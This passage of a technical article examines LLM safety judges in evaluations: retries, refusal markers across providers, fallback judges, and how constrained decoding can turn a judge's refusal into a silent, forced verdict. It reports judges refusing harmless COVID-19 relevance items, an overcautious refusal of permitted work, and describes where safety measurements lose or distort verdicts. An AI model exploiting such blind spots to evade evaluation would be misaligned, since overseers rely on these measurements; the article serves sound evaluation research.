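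The advantage of retrying over dropping the case is that every response gets a verdict, so the hardest responses stay in the sample. The remaining bias comes from recording whichever verdict the judge first gives in readable form. A judge that gives the same verdict every time its output is readable would not show this bias, however often its first attempt failed. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between attempts, but the judge may then repeat the same malformed output.

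A retry can be more misleading if it also replaces the response under test. Inspect can optionally rerun a sample after an error, and UK AISI notes that this can include generating a new response from the tested model. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 20% of the time, and the judge's provider blocks half of the harmful responses with an error. Of every 100 first attempts, 90 get a verdict, and 10 of those are harmful. If the program reruns each blocked sample until the judge call succeeds, the final harmful rate is about 11%. The rate falls even though the judge made no mistakes, because the reruns replace the blocked responses with mostly harmless ones.

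Whether Inspect treats a block as an error depends partly on the provider and the version. OpenAI's blocks for biological risk used to make samples fail, but UK AISI changed Inspect on 1 October 2026 to count them as content-filter stops. A judge call blocked for this reason should therefore no longer trigger a rerun, though other errors still can.

A safer retry would keep the tested response fixed, limit the number of attempts and record what happened on the first one. If the judge gave a clear opinion in the wrong format, the program can send that text back and ask the judge to correct only the format. This is less likely to change the verdict than asking for a fresh judgement. Correcting the format won't help if the judge refused or ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion.

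### Sending the text to a second model

A second model can look for an answer in text that a fixed pattern rejects. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* documents a large example from a benchmark that asks models to locate and measure things in medical images. Its figures show how much a strict pattern can miss, although they cover the tested models' medical answers rather than a safety judge's verdicts.

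In MedVision's published scores, a model gets credit for an answer only if it puts the answer inside a particular pair of tags. A measurement written in bold or in a mathematical box gets no credit. MedVision had Gemma 4 31B reread the responses of 18 models and find the answer wherever it appeared.

| Task | Responses | Usable answers with the pattern | Usable answers with the second model | Share of rejected responses recovered |
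|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lesion size | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% | 55% |
| Angle and distance | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% | 62% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% | 76% |

On every task, more than half of the rejected responses contained a usable answer, though the size of the problem varied widely. For Llama-3.2-11B, the share of usable answers on the tumour task rose from 14.5% to 97.9% when the second model extracted them, so counting formatting errors as wrong measurements would have made its score almost meaningless. A usable answer could still be medically wrong, because the second model did not check the answers it extracted.

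MedVision limits what the second model can change. That model receives neither the image nor the correct answer, and it must quote the sentence where it found the measurement. The program looks for that quotation in the original response and reads the numbers from there, so the second model cannot introduce a number that the tested model never wrote. If the original pattern found an answer, MedVision keeps that answer. About 0.4% of responses remain undetermined because neither method worked.

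An evaluator could use most of this design with a safety judge. The second model should see the judge's text but not the tested response, or it might judge the response itself instead of reporting the judge's verdict. It should be able to answer that there is no verdict. Checking quotations offers less protection here than it does for measurements, because the program can copy "407 mm" from a sentence, but someone or something still has to decide whether "this is concerning, though vague" means "unsafe".

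A second model is hardly worth using when the judge returns valid JSON 99.99% of the time. It is more useful with older or smaller judges, or with saved outputs that the evaluator cannot regenerate. MedVision also runs the second model on responses that the pattern could already read, which shows how often the two methods agree. Its results can vary between runs even on identical hardware with the least random settings, so MedVision advises researchers to publish the saved outputs rather than expect others to reproduce them exactly.

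## Judges that decline to answer: the JudgeSense results

Malformed output and judge refusals require different fixes, so an evaluator needs to know how often each occurs. JudgeSense, a benchmark released in 2026, counts them separately for 25 judges.

In JudgeSense's four tasks, judges decide whether a statement is true (factuality), rate from 1 to 5 how well a text holds together (coherence), pick the passage that better fits a search query (relevance), and pick the better of two chatbot answers (preference). None of the tasks involves judging whether a response is harmful. All the refusals described below come from the relevance task, where the queries and passages are about COVID-19. They show how verdicts go missing, but they can't be used to estimate how often a safety judge refuses.

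### Two wordings and a repeat

JudgeSense has 880 items, 130 for preference and 250 for each of the other tasks. The judge receives each item under two differently worded instructions that mean the same thing. For a factuality item, one instruction might be to say whether the statement is accurate and the other to fact-check it, with YES or NO as the required answer to both.

A judge can also change its answer when nothing in the prompt has changed, so the researchers sent identical prompts again and subtracted:

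effect of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on identical prompts

On factuality, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict 100% of the time when the prompt was identical and 95.6% of the time when it was reworded, so rewording reduced its consistency by 4.4 percentage points.

All but one of the judges ran at a temperature of 0, yet agreement on identical prompts ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the judge and task. The researchers do not interpret results where this agreement fell below 90%. If a judge often gives different answers to the same prompt, rewording has less agreement left to reduce, so an erratic judge can look insensitive to wording.

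### Verdict, refusal or malformed output

JudgeSense classifies each call as a verdict, a refusal marked by the provider, or malformed output. It leaves refusals out of the agreement score because counting them as disagreement would imply that the judge had given two conflicting verdicts. Treating "refused" as a third label would be worse, since a judge that refused everything would then get a perfect agreement score. JudgeSense counts malformed output as disagreement because the judge did complete an answer.

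That second choice is debatable. A judge might prefer passage A under both wordings but put one of its answers in a sentence that the parser could not read. Its agreement score would then fall because of formatting. Malformed output also includes answers outside the allowed options, such as the "UNCLEAR" that Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned on four factuality calls. For most judges this matters little, because well under 5% of their output was malformed on most tasks.

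Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms of refusal: a classifier stops the response and the reply carries a marker, the request fails with an error, or the model declines in ordinary text. JudgeSense's refusal category includes only marked refusals. If a judge declines in ordinary text, the parser finds no label and JudgeSense counts the output as malformed. An evaluator who wants to know how often a judge refuses therefore has to read some of the malformed output too.

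### Why a quarter of one judge's calls ended in refusal

Only two judges refused any of the COVID-19 items.

| Judge on the relevance task | Calls refused | Malformed output among the remaining calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.7% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| The other 22 judges | 0.0% | 0.0% to 9.2% |

In JudgeSense, 1,000 calls to Sonnet produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed outputs. A program that counted every missing verdict as a formatting failure would report a failure rate of 41.7%, and the evaluator might spend days improving a parser that could recover at most 168 of the 417 missing verdicts.

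Sonnet's results on the other tasks suggest that the two failures had different causes. It refused nothing on preference, factuality or coherence. On preference, 43.2% of its output was malformed, though it completed only 44 of 260 comparisons because the researchers' API credit ran out. On factuality and coherence, less than 1% was malformed. So Sonnet refused only when the material was medical, and its formatting failed when it had to choose between A and B.

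A safety filter for biological topics probably caused the refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes such a filter in newer Claude models and warns that beneficial life sciences work can trigger it. Anthropic earlier suggested that developers who often got refusals from Sonnet 4.5 could switch to Sonnet 4, which had different usage restrictions.

Rewording also lowered Sonnet's agreement on this task by 15.8 points, compared with an average of 3.4 for the judges whose results the researchers were willing to interpret. However, 32.7% of Sonnet's output was malformed under one wording of the items and only 12.2% under the other. Malformed output counts as disagreement, so this difference in formatting appears as a difference in judgement. Two of the five relevance instructions do not require a one-token answer, which may have encouraged longer replies. Even on identical prompts,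 Sonnet agreed with itself only 78.9% of the time. The researchers concluded that the 15.8-point drop is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording and left it out of their main comparison.

### When rewording decides whether the judge answers

JudgeSense records a refusal discordance when a judge refuses an item under one wording and answers it under the other. The discordance rate is the share of pairs in which this happens, and a separate rate measures how often the judge refuses both wordings in a pair.

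The published totals suggest that Sonnet mostly refused particular items regardless of wording, so discordance was uncommon. Refusals and other gaps leave 130 of its 500 pairs of relevance verdicts unresolved. If these are exactly the pairs with at least one refusal, its 249 refusals imply that it refused both wordings in 119 pairs and only one in 11, a discordance rate of about 2%.

Even modest discordance can mislead an evaluator who drops refusals. Suppose a safety judge would label the same 25 of 100 responses unsafe under either of two prompts. Under the first prompt, it refuses to judge 10 of those 25. The evaluator drops them and reports 15 unsafe responses out of 90, or 17%. Under the second prompt, the judge refuses nothing and the rate is 25%. The second prompt looks stricter, although the judge gave the same label to every response it judged under both prompts.

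Comparing only the responses with a verdict under both prompts would remove the false difference, but both rates would then be 17%, and the most harmful responses would still be missing. In JudgeSense, Haiku, Opus and Sonnet all answered the same 187 of the 250 relevance items under both wordings. Restricting the analysis to those items changed each judge's result by less than one percentage point. The differences among the three are therefore not explained by which items each judge answered, but it is still unknown how Sonnet would have judged the items it refused. Depending on those missing answers, its agreement across wordings could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%, a range calculated in the same way as the bounds for unread cases.

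### How providers report a refusal

An evaluation program can count only the refusals that it recognises, and each provider has its own way of marking them.

| Interface | Sign that the judge refused |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The stop reason is "refusal" |
| OpenAI, with an enforced schema | A separate refusal field contains text |
| Others that follow OpenAI's format | The finish reason is "content_filter" |
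| Google | The finish reason is "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" |

A program written for one provider would report no refusals from the others and probably count their declined calls as malformed output. The JudgeSense researchers keep one list of the codes they accept and save the original code with every call. That list could still miss an OpenAI refusal. In the example in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the refusal field contains an apology, but the finish reason is "stop", the same as for a completed answer. JudgeSense included no OpenAI judges, so this did not affect its results.

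Error monitoring misses Claude's marked refusals because the requests count as successful. In a batch job, where the evaluator submits many requests together, a refused item comes back labelled "succeeded". An evaluator could therefore see no errors in a run that had lost a quarter of its verdicts. Anthropic recommends logging each refusal as a separate event and checking the stop reason rather than the field that names the type of refusal, which can be empty.

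The program should also check the stop reason before it parses the label. A Claude refusal can arrive partway through a response, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the text before it. If the judge prompt asks for the label first, a lenient parser could read "safe" from a response that the classifier then stopped.

Newer Claude models can decline a request that asks them to reproduce their internal reasoning, whether or not the content is harmful. Anthropic's examples include a "reasoning" field in JSON output or in the arguments of a tool call, and many judge prompts ask for something very similar. A prompt can still ask for a short explanation of the verdict, so renaming the field and rewriting its description may be enough to avoid the refusal. These refusals have their own category, "reasoning_extraction", so an evaluator can tell them apart from refusals over cyber or biological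 risk.

Inspect converts Anthropic's marker into "content_filter". UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that a refusal is treated by default as an ordinary model output. If the tested model refuses, the sample usually scores zero, as it would for a failed attempt. An optional setting, `fail_on_refusal`, instead raises an error that records the model, its role and the refusal category. It can apply to judges as well as tested models. Used alone, the setting stops the whole run at the first refusal, so an evaluator who wants a refusal rate must also let the run continue after errors. Combining the setting with automatic reruns would again risk replacing the tested response.

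### Refusal rates on harmful material

Evidence on how often judges refuse harmful material is thin, and the larger samples mix refusals with other failures.

The clearest case, though very small, comes from *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), which used a Claude model to score answers from six Portuguese-language models on a chatbot test with six safety items. The judge refused to score two of the six items for every model, regardless of the answer. The average therefore covered only four items, but the report did not show this. Menezes and colleagues then searched the project's earlier results for the same refusal marker and found it in eight files. Their reports now show the number of scored items beside each average and count the judge's refusals.

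Here the prompt alone was enough to make the judge refuse, so the refusal gave no information about the tested model's behaviour. All six models lost the same two items, which makes comparing them fairer than if each had lost different ones. However, the missing items were presumably among the most sensitive, and the four that remained are very few. On those four, the project's own model averaged 9.00 out of 10 and a rival averaged 9.75. Their order would have reversed if the project's model had scored a total of four points more than the rival on the two missing items. On a separate set of 218 harmful requests, which did not depend on this judge, the project's model refused 97.2% and the rival 70.6%.

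The highest figure comes from an early experiment by Azime and colleagues, who sampled 500 judgements per model. For some models, up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked. That figure includes technical failures, so the refusal rate could be lower.

Other recent evaluations lost far fewer verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge responses to HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. Of 28,812 judgements, 4.6% were unreadable, and Zhang did not separate refusals from formatting errors. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, used the same judge to sort 4,065 responses that an earlier check had identified as refusals. The judge had to decide whether each model had declined for safety reasons, for lack of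 information, or for some other reason. About 4% of the judge's outputs were empty. Marked Claude refusals often look like this, but the cause is not established. The study counted the empty outputs as "other". A manual review suggested that most responses in that category were really safety refusals, so the default label probably made the tested models seem slightly less cautious than they were.

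Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate on COVID-19 items probably does not apply to newer Claude models. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of mental health conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 and Claude Fable 5 refused 3. These models were answering the conversations rather than judging them, and a judge prompt might trigger the filters more or less often. The refusals recurred when the researchers sent the conversations again, but the two models never refused the same conversation.

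### What a fallback judge does to the score

Different models refuse different requests, so a second model will often answer a request that the first refused. Anthropic can send the refused request to another model automatically within a single call. The developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three. Retrying on the same model usually produces another refusal.

A fallback is a sensible way for a chatbot or coding assistant to give the user an answer. In an evaluation, however, it means that two judges have labelled different parts of the sample, and the second has labelled mostly the responses that the first one's filters flagged. The second judge may also be weaker, because Anthropic notes that a flagged request may go to a less capable model, depending on the category.

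Suppose an evaluator tests models A and B on 1,000 responses each. The first judge refuses to assess 100 of A's responses and 20 of B's, and all 120 are harmful. It would have recognised 90% of these as harmful, but the fallback judge recognises only 50%. A's attack success rate is then 4 percentage points lower than if the first judge had answered, and B's is 0.8 points lower, so the fallback favours the model that produced more of the worst material.

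Real judges can differ enough for this to matter. In a second experiment, Zhang divided the judge prompts among three models. The average harmful rate was 14.2% for prompts given to GLM-5, 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of that gap comes from the wording of the prompts, because GLM-5 received the wordings that also produced the highest rates with Sonnet.

Anthropic's reply names the model that answered, and UK AISI's Inspect records the same information for each sample, including fallbacks by judges. A change of model is easy to miss in conversations with several turns. Once a conversation has moved to a fallback model, Anthropic can send later turns straight to that model for about an hour. No model refuses those turns, so the usual marker of a handover is absent, and only the model name and usage record show the change. This could affect a judge that reviews its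 first verdict in a second turn.

An evaluator can report the fallback verdicts separately, or measure how much the two judges disagree by running the second on a random sample of responses that the first did label. The judges may disagree more on the responses that the first refuses to label. If the second judge is accurate enough, the evaluator can use it for every response and avoid mixing verdicts from two judges.

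### Five-point scores and binary labels

In JudgeSense, prompt wording affected five-point coherence scores much more than two-way choices. The comparison uses the average change in agreement, after subtracting the judges' disagreement with themselves on identical prompts.

| Task | Answers allowed | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Factuality | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
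| Preference | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Relevance | A or B | −3.4 points |

The number of possible scores accounts for much of the difference. When the researchers merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and scores of 1 to 3 into "low", the effect on coherence shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4. It was still the largest of the four, but only about 1.3 times the effect on factuality, down from three times. Most of the original disagreements were one-point changes, such as from 3 to 4. A different cutoff would have given a different reduction.

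Coherence was also a hard task. The best judge matched the human score 45.2% of the time, while giving every text a 4 would have matched it 34.8% of the time. Some of the instability may therefore come from judges having no firm basis for choosing between neighbouring scores. A safety scale that describes each level concretely might work better, but this benchmark can't show whether it would.

The researchers caution against using this evidence to trust judges that return only "safe" or "unsafe" more than judges that score on a scale. If a new wording makes a judge less sure that a response is safe, its score on a five-point scale may move from 1 to 2 while its binary label stays the same. A binary judge can therefore look stable even when its assessment has changed. Agreement across wordings also doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge that makes the same mistakes every time would have perfect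 agreement.

Zhang's experiment shows that binary safety labels can be very unstable. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve judge prompts with the same definition of harm and the same two labels. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the responses were the same each time. Some of the prompts differed in how they told the judge to work, but small changes of phrasing had nearly as large an effect. In two prompts that used the same method, the rate was 13.3% when the judge was "an expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% when it was "a seasoned content safety specialist". Roughly a fifth of the labels must have changed, far more than rewording changed on any of JudgeSense's binary tasks. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points across all twelve prompts, so the effect depends heavily on the model being tested. Zhang found the widest swings on copyright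 requests, where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful, and none on harassment, where the judge labelled every response safe.

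## Constrained decoding: OpenAI's Structured Outputs

The refusals in JudgeSense were visible because Anthropic marks them. An evaluator who runs an open model on local hardware gets no marker. If the software also forces the output into a fixed format, the judge may have no way to refuse. This is because of how constrained decoding works, which OpenAI explained when it launched Structured Outputs on 6 August 2024.

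Structured Outputs enforces the developer's schema, whereas the JSON mode OpenAI released the year before would allow a judge to return `{"verdict": "probably fine"}`.

In OpenAI's own test on complex schemas, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 with Structured Outputs matched the schema 100% of the time, while gpt-4-0613, a model from the previous year, matched it less than 40% of the time. That comparison changes the model as well as the decoding. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to follow complicated schemas, and it reached 93% without constrained decoding, which added only the last seven percentage points. These figures are now out of date. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, GPT-5.4 returned valid JSON almost every time when the prompt simply asked for it.

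Constrained decoding is older than OpenAI's product. Willison notes in his blog post on the launch, *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, that tools such as jsonformer and llama.cpp already offered the same guarantee for open models. Evaluators can now get it from vLLM, a program for running such models. According to its documentation, vLLM can constrain output to a list of choices, a JSON schema, a text pattern or a full grammar.

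### From a schema to the next token

The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid outputs. For a judge with two labels, they might look like this:

```
Schema:   {"type": "object",
           "properties": {"label": {"type": "string",
                                    "enum": ["safe", "unsafe"]}},
           "required": ["label"],
           "additionalProperties": false}

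Grammar:  output -> {"label": value}
          value  -> "safe" or "unsafe"
```

OpenAI uses context-free grammars, which can describe structures nested to any depth. Some other tools use finite state machines, which generally cannot, but either works for a flat judge schema. At launch, converting a schema to a grammar took under 10 seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. OpenAI stores the result, so only the first request with a given schema is slow.

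Generation then runs in a loop, which Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, give as a short algorithm. In words:

1. The software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
3. The software sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero. This step is the mask.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
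5. It picks a token, adds it to the output and returns to step 1, until the output is complete.

The list of allowed tokens changes at every step. For instance, an opening brace is valid at the start of the output but not halfway through a field name.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write steps 3 and 4 as one formula. If p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, the constrained probability is:

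q(t) = p(t) / α if t is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Here α, which Reddy and colleagues call the feasible mass, is the sum of p over the allowed tokens. The mask changes little when α is close to 1, because the model was almost certain to pick a valid token anyway, but it blocks nearly everything the model was likely to write when α is close to 0.

The table follows the two-label schema through the steps that matter, with invented probabilities and with each label treated as a single token.

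| Output so far | Judge's own probabilities | Allowed | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` 0.70, "Here" 0.25, "I" 0.05 | `{` | `{` 1.00 |
| `{"label": "` | unsafe 0.50, safe 0.30, partly 0.20 | safe, unsafe | unsafe 0.625, safe 0.375 |
| `{"label": "unsafe"` | `}` 0.90, a comma 0.10 | `}` | `}` 1.00 |

After the mask, the ratio of the probability of "unsafe" to that of "safe" is still 5 to 3, because the software divides both by the same α. At a temperature of 0, where the judge always picks the most likely token, the verdict is "unsafe" with or without the mask.

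### When two labels begin alike

Constrained decoding does not always preserve the ratio between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", and the schema does not allow the answer "unclear". For the first token, the judge gives a probability of 0.40 to "safe", 0.55 to "un" and 0.05 to other tokens. Without the constraint, 0.15 of the 0.55 on "un" would have led to "unsafe" and 0.40 to "unclear".

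The mask allows "un" because "unsafe" is a valid label. At the next step it blocks "clear", so the output has to be "unsafe". At temperature 0, the recorded verdict is "unsafe" even though the judge assigned "safe" more than twice the probability of "unsafe".

Reddy and colleagues give the general rule for a complete output, where α₁, α₂ and so on are the feasible masses at each step:

constrained probability = original probability / (α₁ × α₂ × …)

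Counting from the start of the label, this is 0.40 / 0.95, or 42%, for "safe". For "unsafe", the second step has a feasible mass of 0.15 / 0.55, or 0.27, and the result is 58%. If the software instead compared only the two complete labels, "safe" would get 73% and "unsafe" 27%.

This happens because the mask checks one token at a time and ignores how likely each choice is to lead to a valid ending. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be a 1. The three valid strings should be equally likely, but token-by-token masking produces 100 half the time and 010 and 001 a quarter of the time each.

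It is unknown how often this changes real safety verdicts. The problem requires a judge that often favors a forbidden label, and judges in earlier studies did sometimes produce such labels, including "somewhat_similar" and "UNCLEAR". Evaluators can mostly avoid the problem by choosing labels with different first tokens, such as "harmful" and "safe".

### Outputs that still fail

Even with an enforced schema, an output can be a refusal or hit the token limit. A content filter may also stop it partway, according to OpenAI's current guide.

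Constrained decoding can even cause some truncation. OpenAI's Ted Sanders, whom Willison quotes, explained that a confused model can get stuck producing technically valid output without ever closing the object. It continues until it reaches the token limit, and the developer pays for all of the output. In a judge's output, this is most likely to happen in the explanation, because a text field can hold almost anything. Sanders described these failures as rarer than ordinary formatting errors but more costly. A similar failure can occur in JSON mode if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON. The model may generate whitespace until it reaches the limit, since JSON allows any amount of whitespace between symbols.

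A schema can also fail before the model generates anything, because OpenAI supports only part of the JSON Schema language and returns an error for the rest. Every field must be required, and objects cannot allow extra fields. A judge schema rarely comes near the size limits, which include 1,000 allowed values and ten levels of nesting. The restriction most likely to affect an evaluator is that fine-tuned models do not support minimum and maximum values for numbers. The schema for a fine-tuned judge that scores from 1 to 5 would have to list the five scores instead.

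An error is easy to notice unless the program works around it. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on user-written schemas, using a script that retried any rejected request in plain JSON mode. A judge pipeline with the same fallback would keep running after a rejection, but without any enforcement of its labels. The test produced 245 genuine schema rejections: 132 for size or compilation limits, 89 for unsupported rules about extra fields, and 24 for other faults. An earlier report of that run put schema rejections at 62%, apparently because it included calls rejected for exceeding rate limits.

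### Valid output with the wrong content

Small models gain the most from constrained decoding. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting details from a receipt or writing function calls. Each model ran without a constraint and then with two constrained decoding tools, Outlines and XGrammar.

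| Model | Valid without constraint | Valid with either tool | Content score without constraint | Content score with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With 14 tasks per model, these percentages mean that the constraint repaired eight of 70 outputs. The sample is small, but the direction of the change is what we would expect from the algorithm. XGrammar slowed generation by less than 4%.

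Some of the content improved along with the format. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and the constraint forced them to write numbers, which were correct. The constraint didn't fix other errors. One task called for a web search and an email, and Qwen3 0.6B produced only the search, with or without the constraint. The schema required at least one function call, so the output was valid. Llama 3.2 1B produced both calls under XGrammar, and although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", it got full marks.

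None of the tasks involved judging, but a judge's explanation field could hold text just as empty.

### A verdict from a judge that would have refused

Suppose an evaluator uses an open model as a judge, and the response under test contains instructions for serious harm. For its first token, the judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to "I", the start of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and 0.1 to the opening brace of the JSON verdict. At temperature 0 and without a constraint, the judge refuses every time.

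With the two-label schema, the brace is the only allowed first token. The feasible mass is 0.1, so the brace's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. The judge then has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", and the program receives something like `{"label": "safe"}`. This output looks like any other verdict, and the log contains no refusal.

This is inferred from the formula. No published experiment seems to have forced verdicts from safety judges that would otherwise refuse and checked those verdicts against human labels. Several studies suggest that the situation is realistic, though.

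The figure of 0.9 is plausible for a direct request. In *SDialog* (2025), Llama 3 8B Instruct assigned "I" an average first-token probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. A judge prompt that asks for JSON should make the opening brace much more likely than a direct request does.

A capable open model can refuse a labelling task. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to classify 200 prompts by topic and by features such as whether they requested step-by-step instructions. It returned valid output for 192. The other eight outputs were refusals or messages encouraging the user to seek help, and all eight came from the 22 self-harm prompts that the dataset marked as harmful. The model never failed on 19 self-harm prompts that only looked unsafe. The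 failure rate was 4% overall but 36% on the harmful self-harm prompts.

Lyu and Rahmani generated text without a schema mask and parsed it afterwards, so they could see the eight refusals. They did not retry those prompts or fill in default values. A mask would have produced a complete set of labels for each of the eight prompts and a validity rate of 100%.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a related result for an older method of reading answers to multiple-choice questions, which selects the option with the highest first-token probability. The paper compared the selected options with what models wrote in reply to survey questions. The method always yields an answer, but Llama 2 7B refused in its text up to 51.4% of the time. The selected option and the text disagreed on as many as 66.2% of the questions for that model, partly for reasons other than refusal. The model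 also refused every question in a test of moral scenarios but still received a score based on the probabilities.

Constraints can remove other behaviour in the same way. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that several open models that normally called tools stopped doing so when a JSON schema was active. The models mark a tool call with an opening tag that is not valid JSON, so the mask blocked it. The final answers still matched the schema, and nothing in them showed that the model had skipped the tool.

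### How good a forced verdict might be

The forced verdict may well be correct. A judge that is about to refuse has presumably detected something harmful, and it may output "unsafe" once refusal is impossible. Forcing the brace doesn't by itself favour either label, because it divides the probability of both by the same 0.1. If the labels have different first tokens, an evaluator would get the same mix of verdicts by sampling without a constraint and retrying until the judge complied.

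The judge seldom writes a verdict on such material, so its normal accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy here. If the schema includes an explanation, the refusal may also appear there, as in `{"explanation": "I cannot assist with this request.", "label": "safe"}`. The judge has still refused, but because the schema requires a label, it has added one that its explanation doesn't support. Searching the explanations for apologies would catch some of these cases.

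*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) offers indirect evidence on when a mask does harm. Lee tested small models that had to choose a tool or decline, and measured how much first-token probability the mask removed on each item. This amount strongly predicted whether the constraint would overturn a correct decision to decline, but only above about 0.48. The refusing judge, with 0.9 removed, is well above that level, though a result from small tool-choosing models may not carry over to judges.

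Forcing a judge to give a verdict can improve its reported score but leave the evaluator less informed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are harmful. The judge correctly labels all 800 harmless responses and 100 of the harmful ones, and would refuse to judge the other 100 harmful ones.

| Method | Reported attack success rate | Unread cases |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint, refusals dropped | 100 / 900 = 11.1% | 100 |
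| Two-label schema, half the forced verdicts correct | 150 / 1,000 = 15.0% | 0 |
| True rate | 200 / 1,000 = 20.0% | |

The schema gives the more accurate figure. But an evaluator without the schema knows that 100 verdicts are missing, can calculate that the rate is between 10% and 20%, and can read the responses that have no verdict. An evaluator with the schema sees a complete set of verdicts, and so has no reason to check those responses.

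A plain mask would block an apology, so hosted services let the model refuse outside the schema, for example through OpenAI's separate refusal field. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) shows the benefit in a safety evaluation. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a JSON-only schema, returned 34 of 800 judgements (4.25%) marked as refusals. A Somali-speaking author labelled those 34 responses by hand, so they stayed in the results.

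An evaluator with a local judge can get similar information by letting the judge answer freely first and applying the schema only to outputs that contain a verdict in the wrong format. Recording the first-token probabilities before the mask and reading the responses with low α takes less compute, but it won't catch a judge that begins with a brace and refuses inside the explanation.

Reddy and colleagues propose a related method for improving accuracy. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then produces the constrained answer with the draft in its context, which makes the required format more likely and raises α. Averaged over six models and four mathematics and logic datasets, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. In one example, a model asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, under the constraint alone, but gave the correct answer, 14, after writing a draft.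 With a safety judge, the draft would also show any refusal, but the final schema would still need a way to record it. Otherwise, the second step would turn the refusal into a verdict.

### Adding a "cannot judge" label

The simplest way to record that the model cannot judge an input is a third label, such as "cannot_judge". OpenAI similarly recommends that the prompt tell the model what to return when an input does not fit the task. Its schemas can also let a required field be null, so the label field could be present but empty.

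The new label doesn't restore the refusal in the worked example. The mask still forces the opening brace, and the judge can output the third option only when it fills in the label. It might do so, or it might output "safe" or "unsafe" because the prompt is mostly about those two.

Lee's experiment is the closest test of whether models use such an option under a constraint. Lee told three Qwen3 models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to answer "None" when none of ten tools suited a request, and the constraint always allowed "None". Each model was tested in English and Korean, with the constraint and with free generation. The constraint made the models more likely to name a tool, whether or not one was suitable. They chose the right tool more often in all six combinations of model and language, but correctly declined less often in four. The largest drop in correct refusals was from 65.0% to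 35.5%, for the smallest model in English, and most of it came from the mask rather than from limiting the answer to one line.

A small safety judge might likewise give a verdict under a schema when it would have declined in free text. In 698 cases the constraint turned a wrong output into a correct "None", but in 545 of them the earlier output had contained no readable answer. Lee therefore credits the constraint with making answers readable rather than with improving the decision.

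Adding an option can also cause the opposite problem. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions and then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every question had a definite answer. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" had nearly the same effect. The extra option made little difference on multiple-choice questions with four options. This contrast is worrying for a judge that chooses between two labels, because its task is closer to the true-or-false questions.

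Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option and asked again about the questions the models had avoided. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers take as evidence that the models could have answered. But guessing would have given 50%, so if the models could answer some questions and guessed on the rest, they could answer only about a third. Their accuracy on the full set had been about 79%, so the avoided questions were harder than average, and "Unknown" carried some information even though the models overused it.

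These results differ in direction because the experiments changed different things. Lee added a constraint to a setup that already had the option, while Ling and colleagues added the option and left answers unconstrained. Both effects would apply to a safety judge with a "cannot judge" label and an enforced schema, and their sizes would probably depend on the model.

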